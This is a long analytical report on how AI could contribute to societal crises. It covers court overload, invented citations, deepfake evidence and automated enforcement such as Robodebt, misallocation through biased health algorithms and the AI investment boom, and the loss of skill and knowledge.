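The effect of a false court order depends partly on when it arrives. A county that receives the order by phone at ten in the morning has all day to check it, but if the call comes ten minutes before closing, with people still in the queue, staff have to decide before they can reach the state office. An exercise that uses only the morning call will make the checking procedure look better than it is.

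The margin of victory matters too. If polling stations stay open by mistake and 400 people vote late, hardly anyone will care in a race decided by 40,000 votes, but those ballots could determine the winner in one decided by 200. If poll workers have mixed them with the rest, no recount can separate them. It is less certain whether a large margin also discourages claims of fraud. Many analysts thought it had in 2026, but David Becker, who runs a nonpartisan election research centre, told Chopra and Schmidt that such claims had persisted after heavy defeats before.

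A scenario should also vary how much people trust whoever corrects the record. County officials can resolve their own doubts by calling Fontes's office, but Fontes is an elected Democrat, and some Republican voters won't take his word that a recording is fake. The FBI's denial of the Houston story came from Trump's own administration, which may have made it harder for his supporters to dismiss. That advantage disappears if the president himself makes the claim, so officials would need someone else his supporters believe, such as a local Republican who watched the count.

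## Breakdown of courts and law

*What could go wrong* divides the legal crises in the Finnish inventory into two kinds. Five concern a legal system that works badly, for example one that people widely distrust. The other three concern a system that discriminates or oppresses, for example by taking away individual liberty. AI could contribute to both. It can leave a court with more filings, false citations and doubtful recordings than its staff can check, and it can let a government enforce rules against far more people than could get a hearing.

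### More cases than a court can hear

People who sued in an American federal court without a lawyer once had to work out which laws applied and write a complaint that met strict standards. A chatbot can now draft a passable complaint in minutes, but a judge still has to read it.

Suppose a court receives 10,000 cases a year and can clear 10,200, so it keeps up. If filings rise by 10%, to 11,000, and stay there, its backlog grows by 800 cases a year. After five years, 4,000 cases are waiting, and a new case faces a wait of almost five months.

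Extra work on each case has a similar effect. If filings stay at 10,000 a year but each case takes 10% more work, the court can clear only about 9,270 and falls behind by 730 a year. If filings also rise to 11,000, it falls behind by about 1,730 a year, more than the two separate shortfalls added together.

*Epistemic Destabilization* (Singh, 2025) proposes treating it as a warning sign when the material that institutions of this kind must check keeps growing faster than their capacity to check it. This sign could mislead for courts, because a court that already receives more filings than it can handle falls further behind even after filings stop growing.

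Shah and Levy's *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) found that people without lawyers were involved in 41,490 new civil cases in American federal courts in fiscal 2025, compared with an average of 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022. These figures exclude prisoners and mass litigation. The self-represented share of cases rose from about 11% to 16.8%, and total filings were 14.4% above the earlier average. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 self-represented cases for 2026 by May.

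Each case also involves more work. By mid-2025, self-represented cases generated 38% more docket entries (motions, responses, orders and so on) in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT, while cases with lawyers generated 23% more.

So far the federal courts have coped. Shah and Levy found that the share of self-represented cases resolved within 180 days had hardly changed, so courts were resolving about twice as many in that time. Courts may have had spare capacity, and judges may also be giving each case less attention, which these data wouldn't show. State and local courts handle over 90% of American cases, and Shah and Levy expect the effect there to be larger.

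AI's contribution to the rise is less certain. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) compares ordinary litigants with prisoners, who presumably have much less access to chatbots. By 2025, self-representation had risen 6.6 percentage points more among ordinary litigants than among prisoners. The rise was concentrated in suits where people have to write their own complaint, and there was none in California's small claims courts, where a one-page form is enough. The three researchers work for an AI company, though the court records they used are public.

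Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that household debt was rising too, and that people who can't pay a credit card bill can't afford a lawyer. But people who fall behind on debts usually end up in court as defendants, and Shah and Levy found that the increase came almost entirely from plaintiffs. The response also suggests that federal agencies' cuts to enforcement in 2025, the year of the largest jump, may have left people to sue for themselves. This explanation is harder to dismiss, and the comparison with prisoners can't rule it out, since consumer protection matters much less to prisoners.

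Shah and Levy also ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints. It flagged one of the 800 from before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. People are therefore using AI to write complaints, but the results don't show whether they would have sued without it. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that nearly all the research on the subject has this gap. AI probably explains a good part of the rise, but nobody can yet say how much.

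### Invented citations

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier rulings, and chatbots sometimes make these up, complete with judges and quotations. In 2023 two New York lawyers whose client was suing the airline Avianca cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side objected, they produced copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

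The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of court decisions around the world that deal with invented material of this kind. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal data company. That is an increase of about five a day, although some of the additions may be older decisions that Charlotin found late. Of the 1,492 American entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number of entries involving American lawyers rose from 14 for 2024 to 207 for 2025, and the count for 2026 had reached 361 by October.

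The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because it records only decisions in which a court noticed the problem, including some that ended with a warning. Nobody knows how many false citations go unnoticed or how many AI-assisted filings are fine. Paying for a specialist product doesn't remove the risk. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research that found leading legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

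A clerk may need much longer to establish that a case doesn't exist than the second a chatbot needs to invent it. The harm is usually wasted time and money. Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers had won despite the fake cases because they were right on the merits (The Straits Times, *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs*, 2026).

Invented law is more dangerous when it comes from the state. In England, the Crown Prosecution Service apologised to the High Court after two extradition appeals included cases made up by AI. GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (2026), which summarises a Guardian investigation, reports this apology and counts at least 25 court cases with AI fabrications in England and Wales in 2026.

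A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order that cited a nonexistent decision, contained invented passages of the law in dispute and relied on statements from fictitious people. A law clerk had used AI to help draft it. The judge called the errors clerical. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes how an appeals court threw out the injunction in the case in October 2026 and reassigned the case to another judge. Officials have to obey a court order until another court overturns it, whereas a judge can ignore a lawyer's false citation.

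### Evidence that may be forged

Federal prosecutors in Texas obtained an indictment using fabricated audiovisual material from an informant. They later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, notes that nobody has established that AI produced the material, and that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination detected the fabrication.

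The opposite error is to reject genuine evidence as fake. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) describes guidance that Canadian judges should watch for both errors. A judge shouldn't accept that a recording is synthetic merely because deepfake technology exists. In a 2025 Ontario case, the court agreed that deepfakes were improving but rejected unsupported claims that police body-camera footage had been altered.

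Only 15 of 931 American judges surveyed had reported a deepfake challenge, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). This is some evidence that false accusations of forgery are still rare, since a judge would notice them. It is weaker evidence that good forgeries are rare, because a forgery that nobody questions doesn't lead to a challenge.

The committee that drafts evidence rules for American federal courts has been considering two changes. One of them, Rule 707, would cover material that a party admits came from a machine, such as an AI report concluding that a doctor missed a diagnosis. A human expert who gave that opinion in court would have to show that it rested on enough data and a reliable method, properly applied. The rule would stop parties from avoiding that test by submitting the report without an expert. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence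 Challenges the Federal Rules* reports complaints that the rule could also cover routine location data and surveillance footage, and that only rich litigants could afford the experts needed.

The other draft, Rule 901(c), covers suspected deepfakes. At present a recording can go to the jury if there is enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine. Under the draft, as Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause* (2026) explains, an objector would first have to make a threshold showing that AI had fabricated the recording. The other side would then have to prove that it was more likely than not genuine. If the threshold is too low, a wealthy defendant can challenge every damaging recording, and an opponent who can't pay for an expert may lose real evidence. But a threshold that is too high may stop someone from challenging a good forgery.

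Neither rule is close to taking effect. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) recommended no action on Rule 707 for the time being, revised it for further study, and declined to publish Rule 901(c) for comment. In October, representatives of OpenAI and Meta warned the committee that fabricated audio and video will be hard to detect, but Baker Botts thinks the members are still split. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that Rule 707 was more than three years away at the earliest. Waiting lets the committee find out how common the problem is, but many trials will take place in the meantime.

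### Automated enforcement

A government that wanted to accuse half a million people of owing it money would once have needed thousands of officials, and some of them would have noticed if the accusations were wrong. Software removes the expense of employing those officials, along with the chance that one of them will notice a mistake.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, is a well-documented case. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. The scheme compared these reports with yearly income from tax records, and if the two didn't match and the person gave no further details, it spread the yearly figure evenly over the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months with no income would be treated as having earned A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights. She would appear to have been earning the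 whole time she was on benefits, and the government would demand repayment.

People could dispute the debt, but they had to prove they didn't owe it, sometimes with payslips that were years old. Some appealed to a tribunal and won. Those rulings weren't published, and the government didn't challenge them but kept using the same method on everyone else. In late 2019 it conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful, and it later refunded or cancelled debts for more than 400,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

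Robodebt used simple arithmetic, so it isn't evidence of what modern AI does. Its averaging was easy to explain once someone looked. If a model had flagged people using hundreds of variables, a tribunal might have struggled to find out why it picked a particular person. But a system that read payslips could have avoided many of the false debts. In either case, the government would still have had to decide who must prove what, and whether it had to stop using the method after losing an appeal.

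Private companies can use courts in a similar way, and AI makes this cheaper for them too. Georgetown Law warns of debt collectors who file lawsuits in bulk and count on winning by default when the people they sue don't respond.

### Whether AI erodes institutions by design

Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue in *How AI Destroys Institutions* that AI damages institutions even without errors or misuse, because it erodes expertise, cuts decision-making short and isolates people from one another. In their view, courts, universities and a free press survive because they can adapt while people still accept their authority, and this depends on transparency, cooperation and accountability. A clerk who researches a point of law herself, for example, may come to think an old precedent is unfair and persuade the judge to say so. If a model summarises the precedents instead, the ruling may be just as accurate,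 but nobody has questioned the old precedent, so the law stays the same.

*How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025), as quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, warns that without rules to limit AI, "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI is destructive by design. If rules can prevent the damage, much depends on how courts use the technology. Even Marcus, who supports the paper's criticism, thinks it applies to current approaches and not to every possible kind of AI, as he writes in *How Generative AI is destroying society*.

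People who favour AI in the courts reply that courts already shut out anyone who can't afford a lawyer. There is some evidence that AI lets these people in. *The New Pro Se* (2026) finds that quarterly filings by self-represented plaintiffs rose by 54.7% while filings by lawyers fell by only 3.2%, so most of the new self-represented plaintiffs probably hadn't dropped their lawyers.

People who get into court don't necessarily get justice, though. Shah and Levy found that, among self-represented cases that ended within 180 days, settlements rose from about 20% to 23% and outright losses fell from 19% to 13%, but dismissals rose from 60% to 63% and wins stayed below 1%. *Artificial Access to Justice* reports that complaints flagged as AI-written were more likely than others to be dismissed. The extra settlements still matter, because a settlement can be worth a lot to someone who would otherwise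 have given up.

The claim that AI speeds up courts has less support. Cases aren't ending any sooner, and Shah and Levy note that current guidance bars federal judges from using AI to draft opinions. They suggest relaxing this guidance, or sending simple cases to lower courts or a special triage procedure. The Mississippi order is a good reason to start with more modest tasks. Software that checks whether every cited case exists before a clerk opens the file would save time and leave decisions to the judge. Charlotin has already built such a checker.

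### What a scenario would need

Published exercises seldom make legal breakdown the main crisis, and courts tend to have only a minor role. In Arizona's election exercise, for example, officials had to deal with a forged court order, but the exercise didn't require anyone to run a court.

A useful scenario would have to specify how many cases a court receives, how many it can clear and how soon it could get more judges. For example, a court might be able to clear 10,200 cases a year and receive 10,000, including 1,000 appeals against a welfare agency that makes 50,000 automated decisions a year. If chatbots made appealing so easy that the appeal rate rose from 2% to 10%, the court would receive 4,000 more cases a year. Its backlog would grow by 3,800 cases a year, and after two years a new appeal would wait nine months. Each person who appealed would be acting sensibly, and some of the agency's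 decisions would be wrong.

The players would need real choices. The chief judge could put criminal trials first, let software sort the appeals, or demand that the agency explain its decisions. The agency could withdraw its weakest cases or carry on. The organisers could then add a forged recording, or a ruling with an invented citation, and see whether anyone has time to catch it. They would also have to define failure, perhaps as the point when the court releases defendants because it can't try them in time, or when officials begin to ignore its orders.

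The scenario should also state what happens to people while they wait. If the agency has to keep paying until the court decides, the delay costs the government money and gives it a reason to fix its software. If payments stop at once, someone with no savings may lose her home before a judge reads her appeal.

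## Misallocated money and supplies

Misallocation means that money, labour or emergency supplies go where they do less good than they could. It can be as minor as a council buying too many sandbags, but it can also turn a flood into a societal crisis if a country sends most of its pumps to towns that aren't flooding.

AI can contribute to misallocation in three ways. Software can allocate resources using a poor proxy for need. Many institutions can rely on similar models and make the same error at the same time. Enthusiasm for AI can also draw capital into data centres and chips that may never earn back their cost. The evidence is strongest for poor proxies, which have already caused care to go to the wrong patients.

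### Cost as a measure of sickness

American hospitals run programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so many hospitals use software to choose patients. Sickness is hard to measure from a database, but insurers record what every patient's care costs, and one widely used algorithm predicted patients' costs for the next year instead of how sick they were.

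Suppose two patients both have diabetes, high blood pressure and failing kidneys. One sees a specialist every month and costs $12,000 a year. The other can't get time off work, sees a doctor twice a year and costs $5,000. Because the algorithm ranks patients by predicted cost, it gives the last place on the programme to the first patient, who already has a specialist. Checking its predictions against the next year's bills wouldn't reveal this problem, because the predictions are accurate.

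In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues reported this pattern in the records of a large teaching hospital. The algorithm didn't use race, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than equally sick White patients, largely because they got less care. The hospital automatically considered patients for enrollment if their scores were in the top 3%. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that if equally sick patients had had an equal chance of being in this group, the Black share of it would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%. Doctors helped decide who enrolled, but they corrected only a small part of the gap.

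The algorithm's maker confirmed the problem in national data on 3.7 million patients. When the company and the researchers changed the algorithm to predict a mix of health and cost, the excess illness among Black patients with the same score as white patients fell by 84%. The study measured how sick patients were, not what happened to those who missed out, so it doesn't show how many were harmed.

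The same mistake can occur without an algorithm that learns from data. In 2020, Kakani, Chandra and colleagues examined the American government's COVID-19 relief for hospitals. Much of it followed a formula based on hospital revenue, which was a poor guide to need for the same reason that cost was. Among counties that received similar amounts, those with large Black populations had a heavier burden of disease and hospitals in worse financial shape.

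In 2024 the US health department issued a rule requiring hospitals and insurers that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in such tools. That should catch some bad measures, but not those that harm groups the law doesn't protect. After a flood, for example, software that sends water to the districts with the most calls for help will send too little to a district where the phone masts are down.

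AI can also improve on the measures governments already use. During the pandemic, Togo sent emergency cash to people's phones and used satellite images and phone records to estimate who was poorest. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) found that this wrongly excluded 4% to 21% fewer people than the area-based options the government had considered. A full register of households would have worked even better, but Togo didn't have one.

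### Many institutions with the same model

The cost algorithm did more damage because so many hospitals used it or a similar one. If each hospital had chosen its own measure, only some would have chosen badly.

Banks could share an error in the same way. Suppose ten banks each use a model to judge loans to one industry, and each model has a 10% chance of badly underestimating the risk. If the models err independently, the chance that at least five banks get it wrong at once is about 1 in 600. If all ten rent the same model, the chance is 1 in 10. Each bank's own chance of error is 10% either way, so no bank could discover the danger by testing its own model.

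Regulators worry particularly about trading, where one firm's sales lower the price and give the next firm a reason to sell. In an April 2026 letter to Parliament, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden said the Bank and its foreign counterparts were studying whether AI trading agents would "herd" and so make a sell-off worse, according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. A related project lets central banks watch language models manage portfolios in a simulated market.

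So far this is mostly a worry about the future. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026), trading firms use their more autonomous AI systems mainly for research, coding and other low-risk work, and rarely let them trade on their own. That could change quickly if the systems start to outperform older models in tests.

Two recent sell-offs of UK government bonds show why speed matters, although AI didn't cause them. In autumn 2022, funds that managed pension money with similar borrowing strategies sold heavily within a week, disrupting the market so badly that the Bank of England had to intervene. In spring 2026, hedge funds sold about twice as much, but over a month, and other investors were willing to buy. If AI agents all decided to sell within seconds, such buyers would have much less time to respond.

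### The AI investment boom

AI companies make up about half the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, up from a quarter in 2022. The index accounts for about half the value of the world's stock market, so roughly a quarter of the value of all listed shares depends on how AI turns out.

The spending is rising faster than analysts expected. In December 2025, analysts expected the five largest builders of data centres (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, known as hyperscalers) to invest less than $600 billion in 2028. By July 2026, the estimate was over $1 trillion. The companies used to fund most of this from their own income, but they increasingly borrow. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that their AI-related bond sales will more than double in 2026, to over $305 billion.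 Their obligations exceed $4 trillion including commitments kept off their balance sheets, such as long leases and guarantees, according to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*.

Some of the financing is circular. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, and that company spends the money on the chip maker's chips, the chip maker can report $10 billion of sales even if no member of the public has paid for AI. Much of the debt runs for more than ten years, but a data centre can become outdated much sooner if it can't support the latest chips.

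The Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned the G20 governments in an August letter that the combination of investors' borrowing, high prices, market concentration and optimism about AI could make a fall in prices worse. Roland (2026) reports in *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability* that Andrew Bailey, who signed the letter, singled out the growing cross-investment between AI companies and large technology firms. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, so the two institutions' warnings shouldn't count as independent opinions.

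There are good reasons to think the spending is justified. Earnings have kept beating expectations, most of the big borrowers have high credit ratings and modest debts, and customers still want older chips because there aren't enough new ones. AI investment has supported growth in the United States and East Asia, and Bailey thinks it is helping the British economy too, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). He also points out that investors can be right that AI will be profitable and still pay too much for it. He said of AI companies, "Everybody's priced to be a winner", as quoted in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

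Money and supplies are misallocated when data centres stand half empty, and when homes and power lines go unbuilt because AI companies outbid everyone else for loans, electricians and electricity. A fall in share prices isn't misallocation in itself. If a share drops from £100 to £50, the shareholder is poorer, but the data centre is still there and may be just as useful.

In July the Bank of England found little evidence that AI companies were crowding out other borrowers. By the November edition of its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), it thought AI investment might be helping to push up interest rates around the world. If so, a family with a mortgage would be paying slightly more because of the boom. This doesn't prove that the money is going to the wrong place, since a very good investment would also attract capital and raise rates. Nobody will know whether AI was a good investment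 until the data centres have had several years to generate returns.

According to The Business Times' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, major share indices fell by about 4% to 6% over three months in the autumn, but the falls hardly spread to other markets.

### Stress tests

In a financial stress test, a regulator invents a severe but plausible shock and works out whether banks and other firms would survive it. The Bank of England has analysed one AI shock, included AI in a broader test and announced a third exercise for 2027.

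| Exercise | Assumptions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in AI share prices | US shares drop 45% over six quarters, the extra interest companies pay to borrow rises by 3.5 percentage points, and the dollar weakens | Published July 2026 |
| Private markets exercise | Five-year global recession in which shares drop 35%, inflation reaches 7% and the UK economy shrinks by 4%; AI valuations fall and its development slows | Under way, final report due in the first half of 2027 |
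| Cyber and operational resilience test | Disruption to financial services involving the most advanced AI | Announced for 2027 |

In the analysis of AI share prices, investors decide that AI will be less productive and profitable than they hoped, and UK output falls by 2.2 percentage points. About half of that fall comes from higher borrowing costs for companies and only about a third from share prices, so people who own no shares could still lose their jobs. The Bank concluded that British banks would cope, because they had already passed tests that covered an economic shock this large. But government bond markets keep working well in the scenario, and the Bank says the consequences could have been more serious if they had come under pressure. That is a large qualification, because the UK government bond market did come under pressure in 2022.

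The private markets exercise covers loans and company stakes that don't trade on public exchanges. An unspecified geopolitical shock to supply chains triggers the recession in its scenario, according to the Miami Herald's *Bank of England tests resilience of private markets to severe global shock* (2026). AI makes the recession worse.

Forty-six firms will say what they would do in the recession, and the Bank will combine their answers, which can reveal shared errors that testing firms one at a time would miss. In a similar earlier exercise, the Bank asked investment funds what they would do if banks cut their lending, and many replied that they would have to close positions financed with those loans. Any one fund could probably do that without much trouble, but if they all tried at once, they would drive down the price.

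The 2027 test covers cyber attacks and outages, not valuations. It is relevant here because money that can't be moved, such as wages in a frozen account, is also misallocated. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), 88% of financial firms that answered a survey expected advanced AI's cyber abilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years. AI is also a candidate for the next system-wide exercise after the one on private markets, but Claims Journal reported that the Bank had not decided as of October.

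### The Citrini scenario

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini and Shah, 2026) is the best-known scenario of an AI-driven economic crisis. It came from two investors: James van Geelen, who runs the small firm Citrini Research, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur, according to eFinancialCareers' *Citrini Research's apocalyptic Substack came from an ex-Citadel analyst early to AI*. In the scenario, published in February, they asked what would happen if the optimists were right about AI and that itself caused the problem.

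The essay looks back from June 2028. American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has lost 38% from its peak, according to the newsletter baselinecrypto. The causal chain goes roughly like this:

- AI agents become cheap and capable enough to do a great deal of office work, so companies cut staff and wages.
- People who have lost income spend less.
- Companies that sell to them lose revenue and replace more staff with AI to save money, which reduces spending again.
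- Software and payment companies lose business, well-paid borrowers struggle with their mortgages, and losses spread through investments that had all depended on the same assumptions.

The essay was presented as a thought exercise, not a forecast, according to Askwho Casts AI, a podcast that recorded it, but investors took it seriously. It appeared on a Sunday, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the market dip that week might be the first caused partly by a self-published work of fiction. It is hard to say how much the essay contributed, because new AI models were already making investors doubt the future of software companies.

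Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, published a rebuttal of the essay within days. It said the essay ignored the fundamentals of macroeconomics, according to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The most disputed claim is that lost wages would lead to a fall in total spending.

Suppose companies replace workers who earned £100 million with AI that costs £20 million. The AI company and its suppliers receive £20 million, and the other £80 million becomes profit or lower prices. If the £80 million all becomes profit, the people who receive it may be richer than the workers were and spend a smaller share of it. If the workers spent 90% of their income and the new recipients of the £100 million spend 40%, consumer spending falls from £90 million to £40 million.

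Several things could then fill the £50 million gap. The new recipients' savings can pay for investment, in data centres or elsewhere. Competition may force companies to cut prices, which leaves their customers with more to spend on other things. The central bank can lower interest rates, and the government can cut taxes or pay benefits. The critics argue that some mixture of these would fill the gap, as has generally happened when machines replaced workers in the past. The crisis in the essay would occur only if all of them were too weak or too slow.

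Judging by past automation, the critics are probably right about the long run, but their case is weaker over two years. After the 2008 financial crisis, spending stayed low in many countries for years even though central banks had cut interest rates almost to zero. Governments also don't always agree on a rescue in time. So the dispute is largely about how fast companies would replace people, which the essay assumes but doesn't establish.

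Share prices fall in Citrini's scenario by close to the 45% in the Bank of England's, but the causes are nearly opposite. In the Bank of England's scenario, AI falls short of investors' expectations, and lenders to data centres are likely to lose money. In Citrini's, AI works so well that people who buy from the companies using it lose their jobs. A bank that had lent nothing to AI companies might survive the Bank of England's scenario fairly well but still be ruined in Citrini's if most of its borrowers were office workers with large mortgages.

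## Loss of knowledge and skill

A society can lose knowledge because people stop practising a skill or never learn it. It can also stop producing new knowledge and recording it where others can find it, or its existing records can degrade as AI-generated text mixes with human writing. As in Citrini's scenario, much of the danger comes from AI that works well, because reliable AI gives people less reason to practise or to write anything down.

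### Doctors working with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that introduced such a system in late 2021. The clinics then used it on some days and not on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The study compares examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after.

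Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648) with the AI off and 25.3% with it on. The fall from 28.4% to 22.4% remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This was an observational study, and no doctors were randomly assigned to work without AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. The workload did increase. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. Doctors in a hurry may miss growths, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. Hurrying could also explain why the rate with AI was lower than the rate before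 AI arrived, although that difference may be due to chance.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports a further objection, that neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the number of advanced adenomas fell significantly. The first point is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per examination fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43. That is similar to the fall in the main measure, and it only narrowly missed statistical significance. But the number of advanced adenomas, which matter most to patients, hardly changed.

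A newer trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
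|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' improvement while using AI was statistically significant, but the trial could have missed a modest decline. For the experienced doctors, the plausible range for the last phase includes a fall to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in that phase, and the whole group had had many months of extra practice by then.

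Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, whereas the Polish doctors still used it on other days. If both results are right, the Polish doctors may have been paying less attention because they were used to having help, and might have recovered once they stopped using AI altogether. Permanent damage would then be less of a concern, but a sudden AI failure would still be a problem because doctors would still be used to the help.

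### Skills that people never learn

*When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) distinguishes deskilling, the loss of a skill somebody already has, from "never-skilling", the failure to acquire it during training. The evidence for never-skilling is better because researchers can randomly assign some learners to use AI and then test everyone without it.

In one such experiment, 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI scored about 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for those without it. In another experiment, with nearly 1,000 high-school students, access to a GPT-4 tutor raised practice grades by 48% but lowered results by 17% on exams taken without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports trials with 1,222 people on tasks such as mathematics and reading comprehension. Participants given AI did better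 while they had it, but after it was removed they did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had it.

AI's effect on skill seems to depend heavily on how people use it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that the harm in the trials with 1,222 people was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. It also describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. The people who gained had mostly asked the assistant to explain concepts. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the more diligent ones may simply have preferred explanations.

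That choice also depends on convenience. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people asked for AI help more often when it cost them less, and that those who asked did worse afterwards. Ordinary chatbots give complete answers immediately and charge little or nothing for each one. So AI probably impairs learning when it does the work for people, but these experiments are short, and it isn't known how much of the effect would remain after years in a job.

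A profession can lose a skill without anyone forgetting it, if new members never learn it. Suppose 5% of a hospital's doctors retire each year, oldest first, and none of their replacements learns to work without AI. After ten years, half the doctors can't work without AI, and after twenty years none can.

### When good advice reduces common knowledge

A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient and also adds a little to medical knowledge, perhaps by publishing the case or telling colleagues. She does all the work, but strangers get most of the benefit of that contribution. If an AI gives her a good answer about the patient, she has less reason to do the work, and if she skips it, the contribution is lost too.

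*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) turns this idea into a mathematical model. The model separates general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of a particular case. Personal effort produces both. In the basic model, AI gives only advice about the case, and that advice is worthless to someone without the general knowledge to apply it.

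General knowledge also goes out of date, because new diseases and treatments appear. The model measures the stock of it as precision, which is one divided by the remaining uncertainty. If X is the stock, C is what everybody adds in one period, and D is the uncertainty that changes in the world create, then the next period's stock is:

1 / (1 / (X + C) + D)

If D is 0.01, X is 50 and people add 50, the stock rises to 100, and changes in the world bring it back to 50, so it holds steady. If AI advice makes people learn less and they add only 20, the stock falls to about 41 in the next period. It would eventually settle at about 36 if they kept adding 20. But studying a particular case is less useful to someone with less general knowledge to apply to it, so people put in even less effort and the stock falls further.

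Whether this ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when learning benefits them less. Economists call this sensitivity elasticity. If the benefit falls by 1% and effort falls by 3%, the elasticity is 3. In this model the critical value is 4, which comes from comparing the effort people make with the effort needed to sustain knowledge.

Suppose general knowledge is already very scarce, people are making just enough effort to maintain it, and the stock then falls to a quarter of its previous level. The payoff from learning halves, and maintaining the smaller stock takes a sixteenth of the previous effort. If the elasticity of effort with respect to the payoff is 3, effort falls to an eighth, which is more than enough, so knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 5, effort falls to a thirty-second, which is half of what is needed, and knowledge dwindles towards zero.

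Below an elasticity of 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge but doesn't wipe it out. Above 4, there is a tipping point, and a society that starts below it loses all its general knowledge. More accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy no starting amount is enough to prevent the loss.

In both cases, people are best off with AI that is good but not perfect. Improving poor advice helps them a lot. Once the advice is very good, further improvement helps little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more harm.

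Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the research, describes a possible moratorium on such AI while knowledge recovers, followed by a permanent cap on its accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, think this is politically unrealistic, since no company wants to make its product worse and countries would struggle to check each other's models. They prefer the model's other remedy, better ways for people to pool what they learn, which always makes people better off. Pooling has diminishing returns, though. In very large communities, each tenfold increase in the number of people sharing knowledge raises the accuracy society can tolerate by about the same fixed amount.

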